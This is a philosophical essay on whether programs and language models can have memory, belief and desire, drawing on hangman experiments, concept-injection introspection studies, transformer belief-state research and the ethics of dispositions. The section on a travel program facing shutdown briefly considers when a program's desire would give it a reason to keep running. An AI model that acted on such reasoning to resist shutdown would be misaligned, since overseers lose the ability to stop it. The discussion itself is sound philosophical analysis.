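In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail at the game because they have nowhere to keep the secret word. A model chose a word and a simple program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into several copies. They asked one copy to reveal the word, and asked the others about the revealed word and four more that also fitted the letters so far. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

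Four models that saw only the conversation passed 2% to 12% of games. Adding software that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation hardly helped, since the secret word had never appeared there. When the models kept a short private note and rewrote it every turn, they passed 76% to 100% of games. Keeping all their private reasoning worked about as well but took roughly ten times as much text. Notes were less reliable when the model played a patient with a hidden illness, where one model passed only 18% of the time.

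These results are consistent with Alexander's theorem that private memory gives no advantage, because he compares single histories. In one unbroken game, a model without notes could answer each question in a way that fits its earlier answers. After a split, neither copy can see the other's answers, so one may accept "jazz" while the other accepts "fuzzy". Two copies with the same note would both accept "jazz".

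Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no agent limited to the public conversation can both leave more than one secret possible and answer consistently with a fixed one. The proof assumes that the same conversation could fit either of two secrets. A program that always chose "jazz" would break this assumption and pass the test without notes. But its answers would follow a fixed rule and contain no trace of an earlier choice. Passing therefore counts as evidence of memory only if the program could have chosen a different word.

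Companies have since replaced all the models used in these experiments, and a newer model may well play better. But the effect of the notes doesn't depend on a model's general ability, since the same four models failed without notes and mostly succeeded with them. The notes gave the models a trace of their choice, and the games stayed just as finite, with the same length and the same possible guesses.

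### Traces outside the text

Besides the text, a language model keeps intermediate results for each word it has read, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Normally the text determines these results, so they add no information about the past beyond what the text contains, and software can delete them and recover them by having the model reread the conversation.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, deliberately broke this connection. While the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a fixed conversation, they altered its internal activity to represent a concept, such as death or music. They then stopped interfering and asked the model whether anyone had planted a concept. The text was the same with or without a planted concept, so the model could detect the change only through its stored results. When asked plainly, it almost always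 said no. When the prompt also explained how such detection might work, the probability of a yes was 39.9% after a planted concept and 0.8% otherwise.

The researchers also asked the model to pick the concept from a list of nine. They read its internal activity just before the final layers and found that, under the best prompt, it identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89% of cases, but never "cats" or "bread". This comes close to trace memory, since a past event left a state in the model that later helped to produce a report of it. But the evidence for the report is patchy, because in some conditions the planted concept also changed the model's answers to confusing factual questions, sometimes more than it changed the answers about planting.

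Something similar can happen when software removes part of the text. In the system that *MEMENTO* (2026) describes, a model summarises its reasoning in blocks, and the software then deletes the original blocks. The researchers hid a five-digit passcode in one block and examined the results stored for a summary that the model wrote after that block was deleted. A small network trained on those results identified the digits with 26.7% accuracy in one model and 23.0% in another, against 10% by chance. Accuracy was at chance for a summary written before the passcode appeared. The stored results therefore kept a faint trace of the passcode after its text was deleted. This shows that they depended on the past, but not that the model could recall the passcode, because the researchers' network identified the digits.

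## Belief in a program with finitely many histories

The man who painted a farmyard from his childhood had kept a trace of it, but he didn't believe he had ever seen it. So even if the bell program's mark is a kind of memory, the program may not believe that the bell has rung. To decide whether it does, we need a way to work out a machine's beliefs from its states.

### McCarthy's test

McCarthy begins with a machine whose structure we know. We can write a rule B(s, p) that specifies whether this machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. The sentences are in a language we choose for our convenience, and the machine doesn't have to contain anything like them. This lets us talk about the beliefs of dogs and corporations without assuming that they think in English.

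Bad rules of this kind are easy to write. For example, a rule could attribute to a lamp the belief that Napoleon won at Waterloo whenever the lamp is on. McCarthy thought no single formula could pick out the right beliefs for every machine in every environment, so he proposed a test for whole rules instead. A rule B passes the test, written β(W, M, B), if it gives a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. He called this a *second-order definition* because it applies to rules that attribute beliefs and only indirectly to machines. A good account attributes to the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true.

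The test includes the earlier conditions that beliefs should change sensibly, make the machine's behaviour fairly rational and be no more numerous than necessary. The beliefs in each state should also include some obvious consequences of one another and be as consistent as possible, though McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to attribute inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people. A new belief should follow from old ones or come from a message or an observation. Anything the machine asserts should be among its beliefs, unless we also attribute to it a reason to lie. A rule for attributing beliefs is better if it fits a whole family of machines.

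All these conditions concern the beliefs in a state, the step from one state to the next, or what the machine does, not how long the machine will run or how many histories it could have. Only one of McCarthy's reasons for attributing beliefs depends on such numbers. He says that attributing them may let us draw general conclusions about a program that no finite number of simulations could give us. For the bell program, 88,572 simulations would cover everything it could do in 10 steps. But this affects only how useful the attribution is, which McCarthy distinguished from whether it is legitimate.

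His simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when it is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. His rule gives the thermostat three possible beliefs ("the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK") and the goal that the room should be OK. The beliefs come from observation, they don't conflict, and the thermostat acts on them to serve its goal. It has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. When the room is close to the set temperature, the heat may be on or off, depending on what happened earlier. The past can therefore affect a system without affecting the beliefs we attribute to it.

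McCarthy adds that the thermostat needn't understand the concept of "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. He admits that we gain little by attributing beliefs to a single thermostat, but the same three beliefs fit thermostats in general, however they measure the temperature.

### The bell program and its table

The bell program passes in much the same way. Let B assign "the bell has rung" to the state with the mark and "the bell has not rung" to the state without it, and give the program the goal of answering questions correctly. No state has both beliefs. The belief changes only when the program observes a bell, and the program's answers agree with its beliefs.

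One difficulty is that other rules fit too. We could say that the mark is the belief that "yes" is the right thing to say, which isn't a belief about bells. McCarthy compares his test to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short, and the bell program is like a very short message. He held that a system believes something in a given state only if every reasonably good rule ascribes that belief to it in that state. So if both rules are reasonably good, the program doesn't definitely believe that the bell has rung.

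His preference for rules that fit a whole family of machines favours "the bell has rung" a little over "the right answer is yes". Similar programs might open a gate or switch on a lamp after a bell, and the first description fits them all, while the second fits only those that answer questions. Someone could still reasonably say that this program does too little for us to be sure what it believes. Its belief would be more definite if it used the mark in more ways, for instance to open the gate and to stop sending a reminder, even if the operator still cut the power after 10 steps. Letting it run for ever without adding such uses wouldn't make the belief more definite.

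In the table machine, we can assign the belief "the bell has rung" to the 28,501 places that it reaches after a bell, and "the bell has not rung" to the other 1,023. These attributions pass the same tests as before. We assign the table machine two beliefs, as we did the bell program, and they change on the same occasions. If economy means using few beliefs, the rule is equally economical for both machines.

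The table machine may even have more beliefs than the bell program under McCarthy's test. He wanted to treat changes inside a machine as changes of belief where this is reasonable. The table machine moves to a new place at every step, and the belief that the bell has rung explains hardly any of this movement. A richer rule could count the machine as believing, for example, that its inputs so far were nothing, then a bell, then nothing. McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs wouldn't rule this out, because it applies only when the smaller set explains as much as the larger one.

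But grouping the 28,501 places together is somewhat artificial. If the programmers numbered the places at random, we would need a long list to specify the group, and the machine never uses that list. The stored replies agree only because whoever filled in the table made them agree.

The table machine can make a kind of mistake that the bell program can't. Suppose a slamming door sets off the bell program's sensor. The program makes its mark and answers yes to every later question, and it is natural to say that it falsely believes the bell has rung. McCarthy points out that people often find faults in programs by identifying a false belief and then looking for its cause. The table machine can make the same mistake if the slam sends it down the wrong branch. But if a clerk mistypes a single reply in its table, it may also answer yes at step 5, no at step 6 and yes again at step 7, although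 nothing has happened in between. Describing this as a change of mind at step 6 would break McCarthy's condition that beliefs change for a reason, and it is simpler to attribute the answer to a typing error in line 17,302 of the table.

### What the three accounts imply

The table machine qualifies most easily as a believer under the interpretation account. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, quotes Dennett's instruction to give a system the beliefs and desires that a rational agent ought to have in its situation. Dennett holds that beliefs are objective, but that one can discover them only by using this strategy and confirm them only by its success. Someone who uses it on the table machine, assuming that the machine believes what it has observed and wants to answer correctly, will predict all 29,524 answers without reading the table. Only an extra condition, such as Dennett's ban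 on exponential search, could exclude the machine.

Jago accepts the general approach but argues that the method attributes too many beliefs. A perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs. So the method implies that a student with a few simple beliefs will do very well in a first-year logic exam, and that anyone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory believes all its theorems. Dennett answers that we should start from perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. Jago objects that there is no good procedure for doing this. A limit on how complicated a sentence the agent can handle wouldn't work, because a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem may have very complex beliefs about it and much simpler ones about everything else. Jago proposes that we should not attribute a belief to an agent that couldn't, given its limits,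 assent to it.

Both machines have trouble meeting this principle. "The bell has rung" implies "either the bell has rung or it is snowing in Oslo", but neither machine could assent to the second sentence. The bell program can assent to only one sentence about the bell. The objection is weaker against McCarthy's test, because he requires only a few obvious consequences. Jago's argument also makes it harder to deny that a program has beliefs on the grounds that it can infer only so much. He says that everyone's rationality is bounded, so a theory that required endless inference would imply that nobody has any beliefs.

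On the functional role account, it matters whether many different inputs produce a single state that guides many different outputs. The bell program's mark has this role to a small degree, since every history in which the bell has rung leads to it, and it determines the answer to every later question. In the table machine, only one history leads to each place. A functionalist could still say that the machine believes the bell has rung, because its current place was caused by a bell and will cause the answer yes, and different physical states can play that role at different times. But then the role belongs to a large group of places that have nothing else in common. Many functionalists would want more, since they use beliefs to explain behaviour, and the group explains nothing that the table's individual lines don't.

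On the representation account, the mark could plausibly be a belief if its function is to indicate a bell. The table machine's place indicates the exact order of its inputs, so if it represents anything, it represents the whole history. We could work out from that history that the bell has rung, but the machine doesn't, because it goes straight from its place to the stored reply. Fodor, who takes a belief to be an internal sentence available for many purposes, would therefore have little reason to find this belief in the table, although he might not find it in the bell program either.

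### The tiger behind the door

In the bell program, belief is all or nothing. The tiger problem, a standard problem in research on planning under uncertainty, has degrees of belief, and it allows an exact comparison between a machine that tracks probabilities and one that only looks up actions. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) describes the problem, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the general theory of choosing actions without observing the whole situation.

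An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. At each step she can open a door or, for a small penalty, listen. When she listens, she hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the other door with probability 0.15. Once she opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a door chosen at random.

*Convex Is Back* (2025) points out that a single number, the probability b that the tiger is on the left, fully describes what the agent knows. It starts at 0.50. When she hears the tiger on the left, Bayes' rule for updating probabilities gives

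new b = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b)).

One report from the left raises b to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. A report from the left and one from the right cancel out, so hearing left, right and left again leaves her at 0.85, the same as after a single report from the left.

Suppose she gains 10 points for opening the door without the tiger and loses 100 for opening the other. If she opens the right-hand door after one report from the left, she loses 6.5 points on average. After two such reports, she gains about 6.7 on average. Suppose her rule is to listen until she is at least 95% sure where the tiger is, then open the safer door. *Convex Is Back* reports that the best policy has this form if she plays only once or forever, but that otherwise it can depend on how many games she has left.

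For a run of 10 steps, a programmer could replace the number with a tree. Its first node contains an action, and two branches lead from it, one for each report. (To keep the count simple, suppose that a report follows every action, but that the one after opening a door is meaningless.) The complete tree has

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023

nodes. Each contains "listen", "open left" or "open right", and none contains a probability. If the programmer fills it in correctly, a machine that follows the tree will do exactly what the agent with the number does.

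Both machines use past reports, and the figure of 0.85 influenced the design of both. An observer could attach a probability to each node by counting the reports on the path to it, but the machine that follows the tree works without these probabilities and has no way to use them.

The difference between the agent and the tree matters as soon as anything changes. If meeting the tiger costs only 20 points, opening a door that the agent is 85% sure is safe is worth 5.5 points on average. She can keep the same belief and act on it sooner, while the programmer has to replace hundreds of entries in the tree. If her hearing gets worse and she is right only 70% of the time, she can change one figure in her calculation and will then wait until one side leads by four reports instead of two. If someone offers her a bet on where the tiger is, she already has the probability she needs. The tree has no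 entries for bets or for step 11. What she knows can combine with different goals, as people's beliefs do, and this is a good reason to say that she believes the tiger is probably on the left and that the tree does not.

Some devices fall between the two. With her 95% rule, the agent's number takes only five values: 0.03, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97. A programmer could write a five-state finite automaton that moves up for a report from the left, moves down for one from the right and returns to the middle after opening a door. Kaelbling and colleagues show that one can sometimes extract such a controller from a problem's solution. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) describes these controllers as an alternative to beliefs, since they keep only the relevant bits of the history in a finite memory.

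It isn't obvious whether the five-state automaton has beliefs. Each of its states corresponds to a probability and results from many different histories, and it could play forever. If the penalty for meeting the tiger falls, the programmer needs to change the actions in only two states. But if the agent has to be 99% sure, the automaton is no use, because it can't distinguish two agreeing reports from three. Like the bell program's mark, its states are enough for one task and not much else. On the functional role account, the automaton is closer to having beliefs than the tree is, but not as close as the agent with the number, and there may be no exact point at which belief begins.

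### Belief states in trained networks

In these examples, a programmer decided whether to use a table or a probability. A neural network develops its own method during training, so researchers have to look inside it to find out what that method is. Many look for a *belief state*, a technical term that means less than it suggests. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as any summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. The complete history satisfies this definition, and so does the table machine's place. The bell program's mark might not, because knowing only that the bell has rung may not help much in predicting when it will ring again. Researchers who find a belief state in a network therefore still need to learn what form the summary takes and how the network uses it.

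Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for one particular form. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, on letters from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a letter with each move. Their main example had three hidden states and three letters. The network received only the letters and learned to predict the next one. An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each hidden state and update all three after every letter, as the agent does with the tiger.

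The network could read up to 10 letters, so it had 88,572 possible histories, as many as the bell program, and a table could have replaced it. To find out what it was doing instead, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers that the network passes to its output stage and looked for weighted sums of them that would give the ideal probabilities. Plotted in a triangle, the ideal probabilities form an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and the weighted sums reproduced this pattern. It appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when the researchers used a fifth of the data to find the weights and the rest to check them. It disappeared when they matched the network's numbers with the wrong histories.

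A further experiment suggests that the network stored more than its prediction of the next symbol. The network read groups of three digits in which the first two were random and the third was 1 only if they differed. Some histories of these digits lead to the same prediction about the next digit but different predictions about later ones. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). They matched the distances between next-digit predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The close match to the belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the numbers from all the network's layers.

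Shai and colleagues acknowledged that their processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and that they hadn't tested whether the network used the probabilities to carry out anything like Bayes' rule.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how transformers compute belief states. Bayes' rule works through the letters one at a time, while a transformer processes them in parallel. In small networks trained on the same family of three-state processes, the researchers found that each earlier letter makes a separate correction to the starting probabilities, and that the correction is smaller the further back the letter is. In one network, each step back reduced the correction to 55% of its previous size. Adding up these corrections only approximates the ideal probabilities,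 and at this stage the network's internal pattern differed visibly from the ideal one. A later stage brought it much closer. The network therefore arrives at roughly the right belief state without applying Bayes' rule letter by letter or looking up whole histories.

Networks also seem to divide belief states into parts. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), when a process consists of several independent parts, a transformer learns to represent each one separately, even if it has room to represent every combination. This can require far fewer numbers. For example, ten independent switches need ten probabilities when represented separately, but 1,024 when every combination is listed. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to several agents that exchange information. It describes this geometry as reflecting "a sort of universal Platonic representation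 of the agent's state of mind", a claim that goes well beyond what the experiments support.

### What a probe can prove

A researcher who can calculate the ideal probabilities from a network's numbers may be doing a calculation that the network itself doesn't do, which is one reason for caution. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this by comparing trained transformers with untrained ones. The test used processes with four hidden states and six symbols, and varied how clearly the symbols revealed the hidden state. The ideal probabilities could be recovered from the trained networks with an R² of 0.93 in the easiest condition and 0.78 in the hardest, but they could be recovered about as well from untrained networks with random settings. They could also be recovered as well or better from a list of the last four symbols.

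This is a more realistic alternative to belief than Block's machine. A table indexed by the last four symbols would need only 1,296 lines here, and a network could easily contain something equivalent. This alternative doesn't fully explain the 2024 result, since Shai and colleagues found that the pattern became clearer during training. Still, their method alone can't show that a network has learned to track hidden states.

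Interfering with the network gives better evidence, just as an engineer learns more from erasing the bell program's mark than from finding it. X sorted the networks' internal states into four groups and swapped states between different sequences. In the easiest condition, a swap between groups changed the predictions much more than a swap within a group. In the hardest condition, the difference was about a hundred times smaller. So the idea that the network moves between a few meaningful states lost almost all its usefulness when the symbols were uninformative.

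Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, applied both methods to six publicly available language models. The researchers gave them 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model they had not been trained on, and the predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. A three-letter alphabet allows about 10^9,542 sequences of 20,000 letters, so the models can't have had a stored reply for each. Across 40 processes, the researchers recovered the ideal probabilities with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

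They also considered the short-table explanation. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters, so its predictions alone could have come from a small table. But its internal states suggested more than a small table, because for most processes they carried information about the hidden state that knowing only how each letter depends on the one before would not provide. The researchers found no such advantage for some processes, and the smallest model often did no better than a method that looks at one letter.

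The researchers then replaced part of the model's internal state at the last ten letters with the values that a different history would have produced. The model's next prediction moved towards the one that fit the substituted belief. Substituting a random belief state didn't have this effect, so the change depended on which belief they substituted and not just on the disturbance. We would expect this if the model used the belief state to make its predictions.

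Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution may have worked only by changing the prediction for the next letter, which the ideal belief state already contains. They found that they could alter the rest of the belief state and detect the change in later layers, but they couldn't tell whether it affected what the model predicted further on. On the functional role account, if the extra information guides later predictions, the state is like the agent's estimate of where the tiger is, which she can use at any later step. But if the state affects only the next letter, it does little more than a line in a table.

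## Desire in a program that will soon be shut down

The bell program's belief that the bell has rung is about something that has already happened, so it may not matter how long the program has left. A short remaining lifetime seems to be more of a problem for desires, because we want things that haven't happened yet, and other people can tell what we want from what we go on to do. A program that is about to be switched off has almost no time left to act, and what it supposedly wants may not happen until after the shutdown, so someone could conclude that it doesn't want anything.

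A travel program is a better test than the bell program, which does too little. A customer has asked the travel program for a cheap flight to Boston next month. The program stores this goal, receives one fare a minute and decides each time whether to book. The operator will cut the power in one minute. Can the program have a desire that may never show in its behavior? Can it want something that will happen only after it is shut down?

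### Dispositions that never show

A glass is fragile even if a factory melts it down before anyone strikes it. Likewise, on the theory that desires are dispositions to act, the travel program could want a cheap flight even if no cheap fare ever arrives. The comparison matters to other theories too, because many claims about mental states imply something about dispositions, as Mumford (1998) points out in *Dispositions*.

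But a shutdown might do more than leave a disposition unused. To find out, we need to examine the simple account of dispositions, on which a glass is fragile if it would break if struck. C. B. Martin published a counterexample in 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes his "electro-fink", a device that detects when something is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead at that moment. While nothing touches the wire, it is live, meaning it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Yet if a conductor did touch it, no current would flow.

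David Lewis discusses such cases in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). A *finkish* disposition would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. In his example, a sorcerer has resolved to cast a spell that makes a fragile glass unbreakable if anyone ever strikes it. A *masked* disposition, by contrast, stays in place while something blocks its effect. A glass in thick packing material is still fragile, but the packing would stop a blow from breaking it.

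An ordinary shutdown is neither a fink nor a mask. The operator will cut the power at the end of the minute whether or not a good fare appears, and until then the program would book one if it appeared. So even the simple account implies that the program is disposed to book, and the shutdown only limits its opportunities to do so.

The operator could make the disposition finkish, as the sorcerer does with the glass, by watching the screen and cutting the power as soon as a good fare appears. Lewis held that if two things are exactly alike inside and subject to the same laws of nature, they have the same dispositions. The sorcerer's glass is therefore fragile, because it is exactly like the other glasses from its production line, which are fragile. Likewise, if a copy of the travel program on an unwatched computer is disposed to book a cheap flight, so is the one the operator is watching. The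 operator could also mask the disposition by leaving the program running but blocking its messages to the airline, so that it sent a booking request but no booking followed.

The case is harder if a booking takes 90 seconds. If a good fare appeared with one minute left, the program would start to book it but lose power before finishing. This is also a problem for the simple account, because the good fare would not lead to a booking. It isn't strictly a finkish disposition, though, because the power would go off whether or not a good fare appeared.

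On Lewis's improved account, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it has some internal property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response if the thing kept that property for long enough. Lewis allows as much time as the process needs, because some dispositions work slowly, as when tiny cracks or irritation build up. In the travel program, the relevant property is the stored goal together with the rules for acting on it. If the program kept these for 90 seconds after a good fare appeared, it would complete the booking, so it is disposed to book the flight even though it won't have time to.

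Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject these verdicts. They defend the simple account by saying that a packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. They would say that the watched program is likewise disposed to book a flight only if nobody interrupts it. This concedes very little to the objection, because people's desires also dispose them to act only if nothing interrupts them. Nora still wants tea even if the phone rings whenever she walks towards the kettle.

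Masks are a problem for Lewis's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the packed glass would keep its internal structure after a blow and still not break, so his account seems to imply that it isn't fragile. Lewis suggested describing the disposition more precisely, as one to break when struck without packing. According to the encyclopedia, this is hard to reconcile with his claim that dispositions depend only on what a thing is like inside. But this dispute hardly affects the objection about shutdown, because an ordinary shutdown doesn't mask anything.

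Dispositions may not be the best way to define desire. McCarthy preferred to look at a machine's internal states, partly because one mental state can stop another from affecting behaviour, as when you think a man is thick-headed but are too polite to say so. The travel program has its goal in memory until the power goes off, so on this approach, as on the representation account, it still has its desire in the last minute.

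### A thermostat with its wires cut

McCarthy would say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold even if someone has cut the wires to its furnace, because saying so could help with repairs. He admits that he needs an excuse for talking this way, and his excuse is that a broken temperature control system differs from a mere collection of parts.

He doesn't ask whether the thermostat also keeps its goal that the room should be OK. But he treats goals as a kind of belief, of the form "it would be good if ...", and the same practical reason seems to apply. Someone who reconnects the wires in a cold room will expect the furnace to come on, and the thermostat's goal helps explain why.

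McCarthy's own heating system is a better example. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he wondered whether one of the thermostats had a false belief. In fact, the downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the flow of hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Saying that the controller tried gives it a goal that it couldn't achieve. McCarthy adds that there was no reason to think it knew it couldn't. A more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, and might try something else.

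However, cutting the wires gives us more reason to doubt that the thermostat has a goal than that it has a belief. Its belief depends on its thermometer, which still works, while its goal depends on what its signals do. If the same thermostat were connected to a cooler, its "too cold" signal would make the room colder. Ignoring what it was designed for, it would no longer be obvious that its goal was a comfortable room. A thermostat that had never been connected to anything would be even harder to interpret. We can say that the one with cut wires still has its old goal because we know how it used to be connected, or what its designer intended.

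Unlike the disconnected thermostat, the travel program can still act during its last minute. Its messages reach the airline, and a booking request still leads to a booking. So if the thermostat still has its goal, there is even more reason to say that the travel program does.

### Wanting something beyond one's own end

A dying woman wants her daughter to finish school, which won't happen until years after her death, if it happens at all. She has this desire now, whether she can act on it, such as by putting money aside for the fees, or is too ill to do anything. If her daughter does finish, the woman will have got what she wanted, even though she will never know or feel satisfied.

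The travel program is in a similar position. If a booking takes ten seconds, it can still get the customer a seat on a flight that leaves long after the shutdown. If a booking takes 90 seconds, the program can't get what it wants, just as someone running for a train that has already left can't. Neither the lack of time nor the date of the flight shows that the desire is missing. The woman may be sad or afraid in ways that the program isn't, but that could also be true if they both had fifty years left.

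A simple program may want only a confirmed booking, which would come before the shutdown. In that case, only the customer wants anything about next month. But a program can also do things in its last minute that are hard to explain unless its goal concerns next month. It might choose a slightly more expensive airline because the cheapest one often cancels flights, which suggests that it wants the customer to get to Boston and not merely to have a ticket. If it doesn't have time to book, it might leave the customer's details and a list of good fares for whichever program takes over. This suggests that it wants the customer to get there even if another program has to do the work.

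In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished *conditional* desires from *categorical* ones. A conditional desire depends on being alive. For example, you want to satisfy your hunger tomorrow if you are alive then, but hunger gives you no reason to be alive. A categorical desire doesn't assume that you will go on living, and can itself give you a reason to do so. For example, people may want to stay alive because they want to write a book, see the world or care for a child.

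Williams distinguishes desires by whether they are conditional on being alive, which is a separate question from whether the person must be alive to satisfy them. A woman who longs to see Fiji has to be alive to see it, but her longing isn't conditional on being alive. The dying woman's wish for her daughter isn't conditional on being alive either, and someone else can fulfill it. The travel program might want enough disk space for tomorrow's records only if it is running tomorrow, so a shutdown tonight would leave it no reason to want the space. But if it wants the customer to get to Boston, the shutdown doesn't make that desire pointless. The desire would give the program a reason to keep running only if nobody else were going to book the flight.

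Williams also argued that a longer life can weaken desire. His title refers to a play about Elina Makropulos, who takes an elixir that keeps her at 42. After three hundred years she is bored with everything, and Williams thought that anyone who lived forever would eventually lose their categorical desires. Whether or not he was right, his example makes it hard to believe that having plenty of time left gives someone desires.

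### Who knows about the deadline

If only the operator knows about the shutdown, his knowledge changes nothing in the travel program, just as an outside deadline did not change the bell program's memory. If he decided instead to leave the travel program running for years, it would be strange to say that the program had suddenly begun to want something.

If the program itself keeps track of the deadline, its behaviour may change. Suppose each fare is $100, $180 or $320, with equal probability, and the program either books it or declines it for good. If it never books, the customer pays $400 at the airport. The program's only goal is to minimise the average cost.

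We can work out the program's best plan backwards from the end. When only one fare is left, the program should book it at any price, because even $320 is less than $400. The average cost is then (100 + 180 + 320) / 3 = $200. When two fares are left, the program should book the first at $100 or $180 but decline it at $320, because waiting costs $200 on average. This brings the average cost down to (100 + 180 + 200) / 3 = $160. When three are left, it should decline even $180, because waiting costs only $160 on average.

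| Fares left, including this one | Fares it should book | Average cost before it sees the fare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100, $180 or $320 | $200 |
| 2 | $100 or $180 | $160 |
| 3 | $100 only | $140 |

The program's goal is the same in every row of the table, even though it turns down $180 and then accepts $320 two minutes later. It still cares about the price, but as the deadline approaches, it has fewer chances of a better fare, so it accepts worse ones. A shopper does the same when she buys an expensive umbrella just before the last shop closes.

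The program may also be wrong about the deadline. Suppose it expects three fares, declines the first one at $180, and then loses power, so the customer has to pay $400. The natural explanation is that the program wanted to save money and had a false belief about how much time it had. If we said that the shutdown left it with no desires, we could no longer explain why it declined the fare.

A programmer could also write a program whose goal changes near the deadline, for instance one that stops considering the price in its last minute and picks the airline with the best food. Its desires would change because of its rules for handling the deadline, but it would still want something in its last minute.

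### A goal or a reflex

The objection is more convincing when a program has so little left to do that its behaviour could come from either a goal or a reflex. With one fare left, the travel program books whatever arrives. A much simpler program with the single rule "if a fare arrives, book it" would do the same, so nobody could tell from the last minute alone which program was trying to save money.

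The two programs still differ inside. The travel program stores the number of fares left, and an engineer could change that number from one to two. After that change, the travel program would decline the next fare if it were $320, while the simpler program would book it. So even in a minute when the travel program has no reason to wait, it is disposed to wait for a better price when it expects to have time.

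But suppose a device has only the simple rule and only ever receives one fare. We could say that it wants to save the customer from paying $400, to give airlines business or to finish its work quickly. All of these goals fit everything the device does or could do with a fare, and nothing inside it is evidence for one over the others. McCarthy's standard for belief requires every reasonably good interpretation to agree. By that standard, the device has no definite desire, so the objection seems right in this case.

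A mathematical result gives a more precise account of the difference between looking one step ahead and planning further. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent can become good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its environment works. Their term *world model* means an approximate list of transition probabilities, the chances that a particular action in a particular situation will lead to each possible next situation.

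Their agents receive a goal as an input, along with the history so far, and respond with an action. A goal can be to reach a certain situation immediately, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues require an agent to be competent at every goal up to depth n: its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a limit on how far it may fall short. They then prove that for n greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate of each transition probability p that is wrong by no more than

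√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.7 and the agent always does as well as possible, this limit is about 0.65 at depth 2, so we learn very little from it. At depth 50, the limit is about 0.09.

In the proof, we offer the agent a series of choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a gate 70% of the time, and we ask the agent to pull it ten times during its run. At the start, it can press a red button to commit itself to the gate opening at most six times, or a blue button to commit itself to more than six. The gate will open more than six times with probability 0.65, so a perfect agent presses the blue button. If we change the number in both goals to seven, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, and the agent presses the red one. We can infer from where it switches that the gate opens roughly 70% of the time, without looking inside the agent.

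Richens and colleagues also prove a contrasting result about *myopic* agents, which are perfect at goals that concern only the next step. Such an agent's choices set no useful limits on any transition probability. If it pulls the lever rather than a handle to open the gate at the next step, the lever must work at least as often as the handle, but it could still work 1% or 99% of the time. A myopic agent can therefore act perfectly without having learned the probabilities. Neither theorem establishes what an agent must have learned if it can eventually reach any single situation but can't manage sequences.

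The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that the probability of each next situation depends only on the present situation and action and never changes. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole situation and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that see only part of their situation. It also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, but the proof then needs δ to be less than a half, and the resulting estimates are less accurate.

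Real agents may not be competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

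These results only partly support the objection. On the functional role account, a desire works together with beliefs about how to bring something about, and a myopic agent may have hardly any such beliefs. But the theorems can't show whether an agent has desires, because they assume that someone gives it goals. Richens and colleagues also say they have proved only that the model is present in the agent's choices, and they make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows.

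This sense of "contains a world model" is also very weak. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that the term is still surprisingly ambiguous and that one can regard even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a world model. In the lever example, a clerk could write a ten-line table showing which button to press for each number from zero to nine. One could infer the 70% figure from that table as well as from the agent, though few people would say that the table believes anything about the gate.

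### A short life and a short horizon

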